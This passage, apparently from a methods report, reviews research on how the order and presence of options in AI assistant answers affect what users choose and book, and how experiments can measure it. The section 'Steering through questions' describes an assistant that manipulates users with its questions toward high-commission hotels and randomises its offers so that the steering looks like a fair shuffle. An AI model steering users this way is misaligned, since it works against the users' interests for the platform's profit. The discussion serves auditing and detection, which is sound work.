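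These figures make the answers look more random than they are, because two lists count as different if even one item differs. If each of ten brands had an independent 90% chance of appearing in any answer, two answers would name the same set only about 14% of the time. The volunteers also kept their usual settings, so personalization may explain some of the variation. In a second test, 142 people wrote their own prompts about headphones for a relative who travels. The prompts had little wording in common, but Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports that Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple appeared in 55–77% of the 994 answers.

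Fishkin concludes that any tool that reports a brand's "ranking position in AI" is "full of baloney". That is a fair warning to a brand that checks its position once. But the order in a single answer can still influence the person who reads it, even if the next person sees a different order.

In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) sent 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity anonymously to avoid differences in personal settings. They asked each assistant each question 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States. Two answers from the same assistant to the same question named different first items 32% of the time. In about four in ten of those cases, both answers included both items but in the opposite order. In the rest, at least one answer left out the other's first item.

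The first item therefore repeats much more often than the whole list does. In about a quarter of the cases Busch-Geertsema and colleagues examined, it was the same in all 50 answers. But only a fifth of their questions were about products, and answers to subjective questions varied more than answers to objective ones. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (*Don't Measure Once*, 2026) studied the brands named in answers to Swiss shoppers' questions about telecoms, sporting goods and electronics. When they repeated a question within 24 hours, on average only 33–48% of the brands named in either answer appeared in both. By this measure, two lists of five brands that share three have an overlap of 43%. Answers a day apart were at least as similar, which suggests that most of the variation comes from the assistants and not from changes on the web.

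The card swap described earlier still works when lists vary, because a coin flip sets the order after the assistant has chosen the hotels. But the result is an average over many different lists, so it measures the benefit of first place to whichever hotel the assistant happened to put there, which may differ from the benefit to hotel A. If A is one of the top two hotels in only a tenth of answers, an experiment that needs 1,200 swappable answers about A has to collect about 12,000.

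A researcher could also use this variation to compare bookings without deliberately swapping the hotels, provided the users gave the assistant exactly the same input. Only chance would then decide which of them saw A first. Outsiders can't confirm that the inputs match, because they can't see the earlier conversation or the assistant's memory of each user. Chance also affects which hotels appear and how the assistant describes them, so the comparison measures the effect of the whole answer rather than the order alone.

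To reweight such logs, a researcher would also need to know how likely each order was. She could estimate this by repeating the request, but if A came first in 5 of 50 repeats, the estimate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that when two items were nearly tied for first place, even 25 repeats identified the one that came first more often only about 60% of the time.

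### How the order of candidates changes the model's answer

Before answering, an assistant often uses a search tool to collect candidates, such as 20 hotels, and adds their details to the language model's prompt. The model then chooses which to recommend. The order of the candidates in the prompt can affect the answer, even though the user never sees that order.

Bito, Ren and He (2025), in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, asked Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to rank films for users, given films each user had liked. They then reversed the list of candidates and asked again. To compare two rankings, they used Kendall's tau:

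τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings score 1 and opposite rankings score −1. With ten candidates the average score was 0.67, so about 84% of pairs kept their order. With 30 candidates it was 0.47, or about 74% of pairs.

Some of this disagreement would have occurred without the reversal, because a model's answers vary even when the input stays the same. In one test, the researchers kept ten films in the same order, and repeated rankings scored 0.90. Reversing lists of the same kind lowered the score to 0.63, so the input order seems to explain most of the disagreement. When Bito and colleagues had the model pick one film at a time from those remaining, the score for 30 films rose from 0.47 to 0.69.

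Other researchers have put a price on the effect. For *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026), twelve models each chose one of five invented hotels in about 3,000 trials. The researchers randomized the hotels' order as well as their prices, ratings and other details. On average, models picked a hotel 2.9 points less often when it came in one of the last four places than when it came first. Raising the price from $129 to $249 lowered a hotel's chance by 30 points, or 0.25 points per dollar, so first place was worth

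2.9 / 0.25 ≈ $12 a night

This average describes hardly any of the models. Order barely affected most models' choices, but Gemini 2.0 Flash had a first-place advantage of about 26 points. If all twelve models count equally, Gemini accounts for roughly three-quarters of the average, and the other eleven average less than 1 point. When Baig and colleagues asked the models to explain their choices, no more than 0.7% of the explanations mentioned a hotel's place in the list.

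In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave models pairs of closely matched headphones or coffee machines. In most trials, one product had an extra marketing line, a higher price or both. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, chose the first product in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. Each product came first equally often, so this is a position effect of 56.3 − 43.7 = 12.6 points. When the marketing line had little influence on its choice, GPT-4o chose the first product about 65% of the time, a position effect of about 30 points. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B chose the first product in about 97% of trials.

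When the two products had no marketing lines and cost the same, every model almost always chose the first. For the models that responded most to price, a price difference of 3.2% or less cancelled this advantage, so order was mainly a tie-breaker. But Llama 3.1 8B and Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing the first product even when it cost 80% more. Buecheler and colleagues tested only twelve pairs of products, all electronics or appliances, so the exact percentages may not apply to hotels.

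These three papers measure what models choose. No shopper or traveller saw the recommendations, so the results, like those for the AI shopping agents discussed earlier, can't show how much order affects people. But they show that whoever sets the order of the candidates, such as the company that runs the search tool, can influence what some assistants recommend.

### Input order as an instrument

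This sensitivity suggests a way to test order in ordinary prose, where an experimenter can't move one hotel without rewriting the text. She could instead shuffle the candidates and then let the model write its answer as usual. The shuffle would serve as an *instrument*, a source of random variation that changes the treatment (whether hotel A comes first in the answer) and affects the outcome (whether the user books hotel A) only through that treatment.

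Suppose the experimenter puts A at the top of the candidates for a random half of users and at the bottom for the rest. At the top, A comes first in 60% of answers and gets 33% of bookings. At the bottom, it comes first in 40% of answers and gets 30% of bookings. The instrumental estimate is

(33% − 30%) / (60% − 40%) = 15 percentage points

She divides by 20 points because the shuffle put A first in only 20 more answers per 100, and those answers have to account for the whole rise in bookings. The estimate applies to answers whose order changes with the shuffle, and it assumes that moving A up the candidate list never moves it down in the answer.

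It also assumes that the shuffle affects bookings only through A's place in the answer. The method fails here because moving A up the candidates may also make the model more likely to mention it. Suppose users don't care about order, and 40% of them book A whenever the answer mentions it. If the shuffle raises the share of answers that mention A from 75% to 82.5%, bookings rise from 30% to 33%. The data are the same as before, so the estimate is still 15 points, but the true position effect is zero.

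Dropping the answers that leave A out doesn't solve this. The model may mention A only to travellers it suits very well when A is at the bottom of the candidate list, but to others too when A is at the top. The remaining users in the two groups would then differ in how much they want A.

The experimenter could tell the model to describe every candidate, so that the same candidates always appear. But the model might still describe the first one at greater length or more warmly. She could prevent this by having the model choose only the order of prewritten cards. The instrument would then be valid but unnecessary, because she could shuffle the cards herself.

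The method is least reliable for models that respond little to input order, like most of those in the hotel audit. Suppose shuffling puts A first in 2 more answers out of every 100, but also changes the wording slightly, which raises bookings by half a percentage point. Dividing 0.5 by 0.02 would then give an estimated position effect of 25 percentage points, even if order had no effect.

The numerator is still useful by itself. In the example, moving A up the candidate list raised its bookings by 3 points through order, presence and wording combined. A hotel owner needs this figure to decide how much to spend on ranking higher in the assistant's search tool.

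### An experiment on presence

Since lists vary so much, a hotel may gain more from appearing in the answer than from moving up it. Cards allow an experimenter to measure both effects at once. She has the assistant choose four hotels and a reserve, then picks the one in fourth place, hotel A, for the test. Each user goes at random into one of three groups:

- A swaps places with the hotel at the top
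- A stays in fourth place
- the reserve hotel takes A's place at the bottom

Filling the gap with a reserve hotel matters when the missing hotel isn't at the bottom of the list. If the experimenter only deleted the second card, the third and fourth hotels would move up, and the comparison would mix the effect of removing a hotel with the effect of changing the others' positions.

The experimenter has to count bookings made outside the assistant, because some users will already know hotel A or find it elsewhere. Suppose 5% of users book A when the assistant leaves it out, 12% when it comes fourth and 26% when it comes first. Listing A fourth then raises bookings by 7 points, and moving it from fourth to first adds another 14. If the experimenter counted only bookings through the assistant's links, the group whose list omitted A would have no recorded bookings of it, and she would estimate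 the effect of being listed at 12 points instead of 7. She could get the missing bookings from a follow-up survey or from the hotel's own records.

When the answer is in prose, she can withhold A from the candidates before the model writes it. The rest of the text will change too. For example, another hotel may become "the cheapest of the four". The model may also mention A anyway, from its training data, but she should still compare the groups as the coin assigned them. The difference between them shows the effect of making A available to the model, including any changes in how it describes the other hotels.

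The presence effect also depends on which hotel replaces A. A may lose most of its bookings if the replacement is a nearly identical hotel next door, but it may lose fewer to a noisy hostel, because some users will look elsewhere and find A. A presence effect therefore has to be measured against a stated reference set, just as a steering effect is measured against a reference order.

Withholding a hotel could harm the user, who may miss the best option, and the hotel, which loses customers. The experimenter can limit this harm by testing only hotels that the assistant sometimes includes and sometimes leaves out when given the same request. Users in the third group then get an answer much like one the assistant might have given them by chance.

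### Why comparisons at turn three can mislead

After seeing three hotels, a user may book one, give up, or write "something quieter, please". What she does depends on the hotels she saw and their order, and if she replies, the next list depends on her reply. The order of the hotels in the first answer can therefore change which users are still in the conversation by the third answer.

Take 2,000 users, half of them hurried and half careful, and flip a coin to decide whether the better of two hotels comes first in the first answer. By the third answer, many have booked and left. Of the 500 hurried users in each group, 400 leave early if the better hotel came first but only 200 if the worse one did. Of the 500 careful users, 100 leave early in either case. Among those who remain, 80% of hurried users and 30% of careful users take the first hotel in the third answer:

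| First answer | Hurried users left | Careful users left | Take the first hotel in the third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better hotel first | 100 | 400 | 40% |
| Worse hotel first | 300 | 400 | 51% |

The 11-point gap arises because the second group kept more of its hurried users. Nobody's habits changed, though the gap makes it look as if seeing the worse hotel first taught people to follow the order later. Comparing only people who sent the same reply, such as a request for somewhere quieter, has the same flaw, because the first answer also influences who sends that reply.

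To measure the effect of the first answer's order, the experimenter has to compare final bookings between the two orders, counting everyone who received that answer, including those who left straight away. To measure the effect of the third answer's order, she can randomize again when a user reaches that point. This splits the remaining hurried and careful users about evenly between the two orders, whatever happened earlier. The result applies only to people who get as far as a third answer.

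### One turn or the whole conversation

Flipping a new coin at every answer also makes it possible to study *carry-over*, which is the effect of one randomized answer on what users do in later ones. Suppose every user asks twice, hotels A and B appear in both answers, and A's share of bookings is as follows:

| A's share of bookings | A first in second answer | B first in second answer |
|---|---|---|
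| A first in first answer | 50% | 42% |
| B first in first answer | 44% | 30% |

Putting A first in the second answer raises its share by 8 points if A also came first in the first answer and by 14 points if B did, an average of 11 points. Putting A first in the first answer raises its share by an average of 9 points, which includes the effect on what users asked next. Putting A first in both answers instead of B raises its share by 20 points, from 30% to 50%. An auditor who tested only the final list would find the 11-point effect, little more than half of the effect of the whole conversation.

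Carry-over also affects how to interpret the 11 points, because that average includes users who saw B first in the first answer because of the experiment. If the assistant normally lists A first every time, the second answer's order has an 8-point effect on its ordinary users, since the first answer has already drawn their attention to A.

With two answers, the average effects of the separate turns always add up to the effect of the whole conversation. With three or more they may not, because the effect of one order can depend on the combination of earlier ones. The experimenter could compare conversations that had A first throughout with those that had B first throughout, but these become rare as the number of answers grows. If a coin flip sets the order in each of five answers, only about 100 of 3,200 conversations would be of each kind.

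Flipping one coin per conversation avoids this waste because each conversation uses one order throughout, but it can't show which answer mattered. For instance, Werner and colleagues' 36-point result with two novels is an effect of the whole conversation, so it doesn't show whether the assistant influenced people in its first message or its last. An experimenter who wants both kinds of result could keep the assistant's order throughout a third of conversations, swap it throughout another third, and flip a new coin for every answer in the rest.

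### How users shape the next list

Users' own questions can make a chat assistant's lists match what they already want. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), 115 Americans researched a controversial topic, such as universal health care, before writing a short essay. The researchers randomly assigned them to web search or to one of two chat systems based on GPT-4, one with source links and one without. All three systems drew on the same balanced set of documents. The researchers calculated the share of each participant's queries that leaned towards their existing view, minus the share that leaned against it.

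This difference averaged 1.5 percentage points in web search, 15 in the chat without links and 16 in the chat with them. People in the chat groups sent about three and a half queries each, so 15 points is about half a query per person. The effect on opinions was less clear. Attitudes and essays didn't differ significantly between the groups, but when Sharma and colleagues later showed everyone one article for each side, people who had used a chat favoured the article on their own side more strongly.

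If shoppers behave similarly, ordinary chat logs become harder to interpret as a conversation goes on. A traveller who already likes hotel A may ask for "somewhere like hotel A", see it listed first and book it. Her preference then caused both the order and the booking, so the experimenter needs to randomize the order again for each new list.

Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, studied a choice closer to booking a hotel. They asked 362 residents of New York and New Jersey to choose a live event in New York City from a catalogue of around 4,000. One in 20 participants would receive a ticket to the chosen event or cash, so the choice had real consequences. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use menus and a search box, a chat assistant, or both.

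People with only the chat looked at an average of 1.1 of the three categories (music, sports, and arts and theatre), compared with 1.9 for people with menus. They were also more likely to choose one of the first ten events displayed (63% versus 49%). Allu and Kagan suggest that writing requests and waiting for replies tired them and left them with less patience for reading the list. Writing and waiting took up 37% of a chat session but under 3% of a session with menus.

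The 14-point gap doesn't measure a difference in position effects, because the menu page listed events by date while the chat listed those closest to the user's request first. Chat users may have chosen from the top because the better matches were there. To test whether chat makes people rely more on order, the researchers would have to shuffle the events in both interfaces and compare the two position effects.

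There is some evidence that choosing from the top wasn't in people's interest. Across all three groups, people who chose one of the first ten events valued their choice about $4 less on average than those who chose a later one. But the researchers didn't randomize how far people read, so people may instead have stopped early because nothing on the list appealed to them. Chat users were clearly less satisfied with their events than menu users, but the $3 difference in how much the two groups valued their events could be due to chance.

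### Steering through questions

An assistant can also narrow the choice before it shows a list, by asking what the user wants. *Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) models each question as dividing the options into groups. The user doesn't yet know the individual options, but she can tell how good each group is on average. She picks the group with the higher average, the assistant divides that group, and this repeats until one option is left.

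Suppose a traveller would rate hotel A at 6 out of 10, B at 10 and C at 0. A is by the river, and B and C are in the old town. The assistant earns the most from A and asks, "Would you rather stay by the river or in the old town?" The old-town hotels average 5, so she chooses the river and ends up in A, although B would have suited her best. If the assistant had asked whether she wanted a rooftop pool, which only B has, she would have said yes and ended up in B, because A and C average only 3.

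Banchio and colleagues prove that no series of questions can lead the user to an option she values less than the average of the full set. In this example, the average is about 5.3, so the assistant can steer her to A or B but not to C.

The assistant in the model doesn't know how the user values the options, so it can't always find the right question. The researchers look for the policy that guarantees the platform the largest share of what it could earn if the assistant knew those values. They show that this policy only needs questions that offer a single option and ask whether the user wants it or something else. A fixed sequence of offers can do very badly, because one early refusal may lead the user to the least profitable option. The best policy therefore chooses each offer at random. In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio compares the fixed sequence to a waiter who always recommends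 the most expensive dish first.

The assistant chooses its offers at random, but the odds favour profitable options. Under the paper's formula, if the three hotels pay commissions of €10, €5 and €1, the assistant offers the €10 hotel first 53% of the time, the €5 hotel first 47% of the time, and never offers the €1 hotel first. A neutral random order would put each hotel first a third of the time. An auditor who saw the first offer change between conversations might mistake this for a fair shuffle, so she would need to check how often each hotel comes first.

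The argument is purely theoretical, and real users may not behave like the one in the model. A traveller might ask the assistant to show her hotels in both areas, or already know she wants hotel B. The model also assumes she judges each group by its average, but a real traveller might think of the old town's best hotel and ignore its worst.

An experiment could test how much such questions matter. The assistant would ask a random half of users about location and the other half about price, with the same three hotels available to both. The experimenter would then compare the two groups' final bookings, including users who left without answering. She could also randomize which alternative the question mentions first, since the order in "river or old town" could itself affect the answer. Shuffling the final list would not reveal steering by the question, because a user who has chosen the river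 sees only hotel A.

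## What users read and choose when there is no click

A search log records each click and the position of the clicked result, but an assistant's answer may leave no such record. If a traveller reads a paragraph about three hotels and phones one of them the next morning, the log will show only that she asked. An experimenter who changes the order of the hotels then needs other ways to find out what she read and which hotel she chose.

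### Reading an answer written as prose

In click models, a user either examines a result or doesn't, but users can examine prose to varying degrees. They may notice a hotel's name and skip its price, or read one sentence that compares two hotels and so examine both at once. The closest replacement for examination is a record of which words about each hotel a user looked at, and for how long.

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used webcams to estimate where people looked as they read answers from four language models. The data cover 1,336 questions from 59 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers chose topics from Wikipedia, asked at least three questions about each, and rated the answers, which appeared alone or in side-by-side pairs.

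On average, people gave more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest. When two answers appeared side by side, they focused on the opening words of the right-hand answer, and on the end of the first line and the start of the next few lines of the left-hand one. They reached the end of short answers quickly and then reread parts of them, but spent more of their time near the beginning of longer answers. People may therefore read a hotel in the last sentence of a short answer twice and never reach one at the end of a long answer.

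Some users read the answer at a steady pace to the end, some stopped partway and went back, and some barely read it at all, so a single examination rate for each part of the text would describe few of them.

The workers probably read more carefully than shoppers would, because they had to rate every answer and spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation. They were also learning about a topic rather than shopping. Webcams locate a person's gaze only roughly, so the researchers used large type and wide line spacing. 27 people did 80% of the tasks, so the averages depend heavily on their habits.

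Few users would let an auditor watch them through a webcam, but a browser extension can easily record cursor movements. In medium and long answers, the cursor followed users' gaze closely because they had to move it to the text to scroll. In short answers, cursor and gaze were only weakly related. A paragraph about three hotels is a short answer, so cursor movements would be a poor measure of how people read it.

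Laboratory eye tracking is more precise, but studies that use it tend to be small. For *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), 24 people read pairs of model answers, one after the other, and picked the better one. Their eye movements differed between the answers they preferred and those they rejected. All the participants had at least a master's degree, and the researchers chose pairs of strongly contrasting answers.

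These differences are hard to interpret because liking an answer can also affect how someone reads it. Chang and colleagues found that people who read further into an answer were more likely to prefer it, and attribute this to people finishing the answers they like. Click models instead assume that a user examines an option before deciding whether she likes it. Long reading isn't always a sign of liking, either, because people may spend longer on an opinion they oppose in order to criticise it (Ji, Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues, 2024).

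Eye tracking is more useful in an experiment that also randomizes the order. Suppose the answer consists of fixed blocks of text, and nobody books a hotel without reading its price. When Casa do Rio comes second, 60% of users read its price and 18% book it. When it comes first, 90% read its price and 27% book it. In both cases, 30% of those who read the price book the hotel, as we would expect if order only changed what people read. But, as in Ursu's study of Expedia, people who read as far as the second hotel may be keener to book than the rest, which could hide the effect of users trusting a hotel more because it is listed first. The 9-point rise in bookings is still reliable because it comes from comparing everyone in the two randomized groups.

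### Hearing the options one at a time

Someone listening to an assistant can't skim or look ahead. If it recommends three hotels and she hears them all, she has examined each one, at least in the sense that the words reached her. Her choice may depend more on which hotels she remembers and how she compares each new one with those before it.

Ji and colleagues point out that speech has no established equivalent of eye tracking or click logs. They suggest measuring brain activity with scalp electrodes, or using other body sensors, but such signals can be ambiguous. They cite one study in which people's skin conductance rose when they met information they disagreed with, and another in which it rose when they met information that supported their views. The best evidence therefore comes from what people choose. *Towards Investigating Biases in Spoken Conversational Search* (2024) describes the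 effects of order in spoken results as an open problem.

Some voice assistants offer one product at a time and name another only if the user declines. Mari and Algesheimer (2021), in *The Role of Trusting Beliefs in Voice Assistants during Voice Shopping*, copied this design in an app for Amazon's Alexa. They asked 180 students in Zurich to buy a pack of AA batteries, which the students could collect afterwards. The app put 35 brands in random order, gave each offer one of five prices at random, and described every pack in the same words. 60% of the students bought the first brand they heard, and 83% bought one of the first three. By comparison, a student who accepted only the lowest of the five prices would have bought the first offer a fifth of the time.

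Because the order was random, coming first must have caused this advantage, but speech may not be the reason. The students had to say "no" to hear a second brand, so most never compared brands. A screen that showed one pack at a time might have produced the same result. Batteries are also a minor purchase, and two-thirds of the students had never used a home voice assistant.

Mari and Algesheimer also tried to change how much the students trusted Alexa. A third of the students first read a favourable report about voice assistants, a third read an unfavourable one, and the rest read nothing. The first brand got 60% of purchases after the favourable report, 47% after the unfavourable one, and 73% among students who read nothing. With 60 people in each group, the gap between the two reports could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that trust makes people more likely to take the first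 option, but reading either report may simply have made the students more careful.

A spoken list works differently if the assistant names every option before the user chooses. The nearest well-controlled evidence comes from a wine tasting. Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues (2009), in *Order in Choice Effects of Serial Position on Preferences*, gave 142 people two, three, four or five samples, one at a time, and asked for their favourite at the end. Unknown to the tasters, each person's samples were all the same wine, so any preference had to come from the order or chance.

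Of the 32 people who tasted two wine samples, about 70% preferred the first. That is a position effect of roughly 40 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 30 points because the group was so small. The first sample also did better than the second and third in every longer sequence. In sequences of four and five, the last sample did better than those in the middle, mainly among people who knew a lot about wine.

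Mantonakis and colleagues explain this with a series of contests. The taster starts with the first wine as her favourite and compares each new wine with her current favourite. If the favourite wins each contest 70% of the time, the first of n wines survives them all with probability 0.7ⁿ⁻¹. The last wine has to win only one contest, so its chance is always 30%:

| Number of wines | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
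|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 70% | 30% | | | |
| Three | 49% | 21% | 30% | | |
| Five | 24% | 10% | 15% | 21% | 30% |

The simple model therefore predicts that the first option loses its lead as the list gets longer. The researchers got a much better fit by assuming that a wine is harder to beat if it becomes the favourite late in the sequence. The better fit supports this assumption less than it might seem to, because they chose the assumption after seeing results from four small groups.

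Canic and Pachur (2014), in *Serial-position effects in preference construction*, turned the idea into a formula and simulated it for options that differ in quality:

P(new option wins) = (1 − π) × Q_new / (Q_new + Q_old)

Here Q is an option's quality, and π is inertia, the chance that someone keeps her current favourite without comparing it with the new option. With equal quality and an inertia of 0.4, the new option wins 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the time, as in the table. With no inertia, the first option has no advantage. When quality varies, the last option's advantage shrinks, because someone who has heard many options has probably already found a good one. Real hotels vary in quality, so the last hotel an assistant names may gain less from its position than the last of five identical wines.

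*In the real world, people prefer their last whisky* (Quigley-McBride, Franco and colleagues, 2018) found that, outside the laboratory, people who tasted many whiskies in a row favoured the final one. Stronger whiskies tended to come later. The preference remained after the researchers adjusted for alcohol content and age, but other differences between early and late whiskies could have contributed.

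It isn't clear whether people favour the last option because they remember it best. The contest model can explain this preference without assuming that memory fades. Canic and Pachur cite a study of song contests in which the pattern was much the same whether people judged after each song or after all of them. To test whether memory plays a part, they suggest giving some people an unrelated task between the last option and the choice. A voice assistant could do this by asking a random half of users about their travel dates after naming the hotels. If the last hotel's advantage were smaller in that half, memory would be part of the cause.

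Across fifteen experiments, Munz and Morwitz's *Not-so Easy Listening* found that people who heard product information had more trouble comparing options than people who read it. Listeners chose the recommended item more often, but they also put off choosing more often, which an experiment would miss if it excluded people who made no choice.

*Recommendation Modality Affects Choice* (Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav, 2019) likewise found that 724 people choosing among three options followed spoken recommendations more often than handwritten ones. In both studies, speech strengthened an endorsement, which is part of the wording, but neither study shows that speech strengthens the effect of order. An experimenter could test that by randomizing both the order and whether users read or hear the answer, then comparing the effect of order between readers and listeners. The effect of speech may also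 fade. Levav says in an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business that spoken information is most influential when people can act on it immediately.

### Clicks on pages with AI summaries

People may not need the links in an answer. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary. On pages with a summary, people clicked a search result in 8% of visits and a source cited in the summary in 1%. On pages without a summary, they clicked a search result in 15% of visits.

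The researchers don't claim that the summaries caused the drop. Google was more likely to show a summary for long searches and for questions, and someone who asks a simple question may not want to visit a website anyway. The difference remained after they adjusted for the form of the search and for each person's habits, but they couldn't fully adjust for what people wanted to know. They collected the result pages on April 10 and 11, after the searches, so some pages may have gained or lost a summary by then.

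People ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one. A session counted as ended if the person left the browser for at least five seconds. Someone looking for a hotel might leave because she has given up or because she is phoning to book.

Rare clicks make an experiment much less sensitive. Suppose 50% of users choose hotel A when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, but only 8% of those who choose it click its link. The click rates would be 4% and 3.2%. By the usual formula for 80% power, an experiment that measures clicks needs about 8,500 answers per group to detect the difference, while one that records choices directly needs about 385.

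Counting only clicks can also miss effects on what people think. In a study of 394 people, *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) tested four ways of displaying sources beside conversational answers. The more visible designs led people to hover over the sources more, but people rarely clicked in any of the four. Yet people who saw the sources in a sidebar moved further towards agreeing with the answer's claims than people who saw no sources.

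### What people do after an assistant names a brand

A panel that records people's browsing as well as their chats can show what they do after they leave the assistant. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) uses one to link conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to the same people's later web visits. Iannelli and Ai work for Scrunch AI, which uses these data in analyses for its customers and so stands to gain if brands believe that assistants send them business. The company withholds the sample sizes as commercially sensitive.

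For each brand an assistant named, Iannelli and Ai checked whether the user searched Google for it in the next seven days. They subtracted the user's average rate in three earlier weeks, which began 14, 21 and 28 days before the answer. Among users with no recorded contact with the brand in the past week, the search rate rose from 2.9% to 7.2% after a recommendation, or by 4.3 percentage points. Visits to the brand's own site rose by 2.4 points and visits to its pages at retailers by 1.0. A neutral mention raised the search rate by 1.8 points.

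Limiting the analysis to these users matters because many mentions are of brands that people already use, as in "your Netflix download". Across all mentions, visits to the brand's site were already rising in the days before the assistant named it. Iannelli and Ai also compared the brands recommended in each answer with similar brands that the answer left out. Searches rose by 4.4 points for the recommended brands and by 0.6 for the others.

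This comparison rules out a general rise in shopping or browsing as the explanation, but it doesn't fully establish that the mention caused the searches. A runner who has heard good things about Garmin may describe the watch she wants in a way that leads the assistant to recommend Garmin, and she might have searched for the brand anyway. Iannelli and Ai acknowledge that only a randomized design could rule this out.

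Their result on order is much weaker. Searches rose by 2.1 points for the brand an answer named first, 2.0 for the second, and 2.5 for brands named third or later. They conclude that being named matters and the place in the list doesn't ("presence, not position"). But they calculated these figures from all mentions, including those of brands people already used.

Nobody randomized the order, so brands in different positions may differ in other ways. A user may already know the brand an assistant names first and have no need to look it up, but search Google for an unfamiliar brand named third. That could hide a real advantage of coming first. Iannelli and Ai found no reliable link between a brand's fame and its rise in searches, which counts against this explanation, but they measured fame only by visits to Wikipedia pages.

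The kind of mention may differ too. An answer that names one brand in passing contributes a first mention but no third mention, whereas a list of running watches contributes both. Suppose recommendations make up 5% of first mentions and 20% of later ones. Using the increases of 4.3 points for a recommendation and 1.8 for a neutral mention, the expected averages are

first: 0.05 × 4.3 + 0.95 × 1.8 ≈ 1.9 points

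third or later: 0.20 × 4.3 + 0.80 × 1.8 = 2.3 points

This gap of about 0.4 points matches the study's, even though order has no effect in the example. If first place did add 0.4 points, this difference in the mix of mentions would cancel that effect and make order look irrelevant.

The paper gives no margins of error for the three figures. The average across all mentions has a margin of about 0.5 points, so if the three groups were the same size, the margin on the difference between any two would be about 1.2 points. Being listed first could then add more than a point to a rise of about 2 points without the study detecting it.

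Searches are also a poor measure of which brand people buy. A careful shopper may look up all three watches and then buy the first, so order could strongly affect purchases even if all three were searched equally often. To test the claim of "presence, not position", an experimenter would have to keep the brands and descriptions the same, randomize their order, and record what people bought.

### Choosing an outcome

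Each possible outcome captures a different part of the decision:

| Outcome | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stated choice | A preference from everyone who answers, with or without a click | Whether people would spend their own money, and later changes of mind |
| Incentivized choice | A decision with a real consequence | Ordinary prices, and options outside the experiment |
| Later search | Interest that leads people away from the assistant | People who go straight to a site or shop, and which option they choose after comparing |
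| Purchase | The final decision | Purchases on other devices, by phone or in shops, and whether the choice was a good one |
| Return or regret | Some of the bad choices | People who never learn that another option was better, or don't bother to complain |

Stated choices are cheap to collect, and the experimenter can collect them the same way whatever the order of the recommendations. The same is true of the collection method for incentivized choices, such as the book choices in Salvi and colleagues' experiments, and the incentive gives people a reason to choose carefully. Experimenters usually record both kinds of choice right after the assistant's answer, when a spoken recommendation or the last hotel in a list may have its strongest effect. Asking again a week later would show how much of the effect lasts.

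Purchases matter most to hotels and shops, but they are rare and hard to observe. Iannelli and Ai got closer to measuring them in a second study, *Straight to the Product* (2026), which tracked users' visits to twenty large online retailers. Within a day of an answer that named a specific product, 2.07% of users visited that product's page, compared with 0.02% in earlier weeks. The study did not record purchases, and Iannelli and Ai say a causal test would randomize which of several suitable products the assistant names.

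Returns and cancellations can help show whether steering hurts users, but the experimenter has to separate users who were steered from those who would have chosen the same option anyway. Suppose 60 of every 100 users book hotel A when it is listed first and 6 of them cancel, while 40 book it when it is listed second and 2 cancel. Listing A first therefore adds 20 bookings and 4 cancellations. If it deters nobody from booking A and doesn't change whether people who would have booked A anyway cancel, then 20% of the extra bookings are canceled, compared with 5% of the others. Comparing the overall cancellation rates, 10% when A is first and 5% when it is second, would understate this difference. A cancellation also doesn't necessarily mean the user chose badly, since she may have canceled because her flight changed.

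Regret is harder still to measure. Asking a user whether she is happy with her hotel doesn't show whether she would have preferred another. In the battery experiment, students who heard more brands before buying were less satisfied with their decision. Hearing more brands may have made them doubt their choice, or people who are hard to please may have asked for more brands.

Whether a study finds an effect can also depend on which outcome it measures. Earlier experiments found that biased search rankings shifted voting preferences. *This Is Not What We Ordered* reports a pre-registered study in which people with mild opinions on debated topics saw search results that were balanced overall but ranked to favour one side to varying degrees. The order didn't affect how far their attitudes moved. Further analysis suggested that people may instead adopt the view they see most often. The order in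 which an assistant lists two hotels could similarly affect which one people book without changing how highly they rate either, so a study of bookings should measure them directly rather than rely on ratings.

### When the log misses some choices

A log that misses choices doesn't necessarily miss them equally. Let p₁ be the share of users who choose hotel A when it comes first, and p₂ the share when it comes second. Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of those choices that reach the log. The experiment then measures

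m₁ × p₁ − m₂ × p₂

If m₁ and m₂ both equal m, the measured effect is m × (p₁ − p₂), which has the right sign but is too small. Dividing by m corrects it. If m₁ and m₂ differ, the log can show an effect that doesn't exist or miss one that does. Suppose 40% of users choose A in either place, but those who choose it use its link 30% of the time when its card comes first and 20% when they have to swipe to see it. The log shows 12% and 8%, although the order changed nobody's choice. Now suppose 48% choose A when it comes first and 36% when it comes second. If the log captures 15% of the first group's choices and 20% of the second's, it shows 7.2% for both.

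Counting link clicks misses most store visits that follow an assistant's recommendation. *Straight to the Product* found that 89% of store visits after an answer that recommended a product or store showed no sign of the assistant's link, and 54% followed a web search. People who hadn't visited the store in the past week were more likely to first arrive through the link than recent visitors were (27% compared with 12%).

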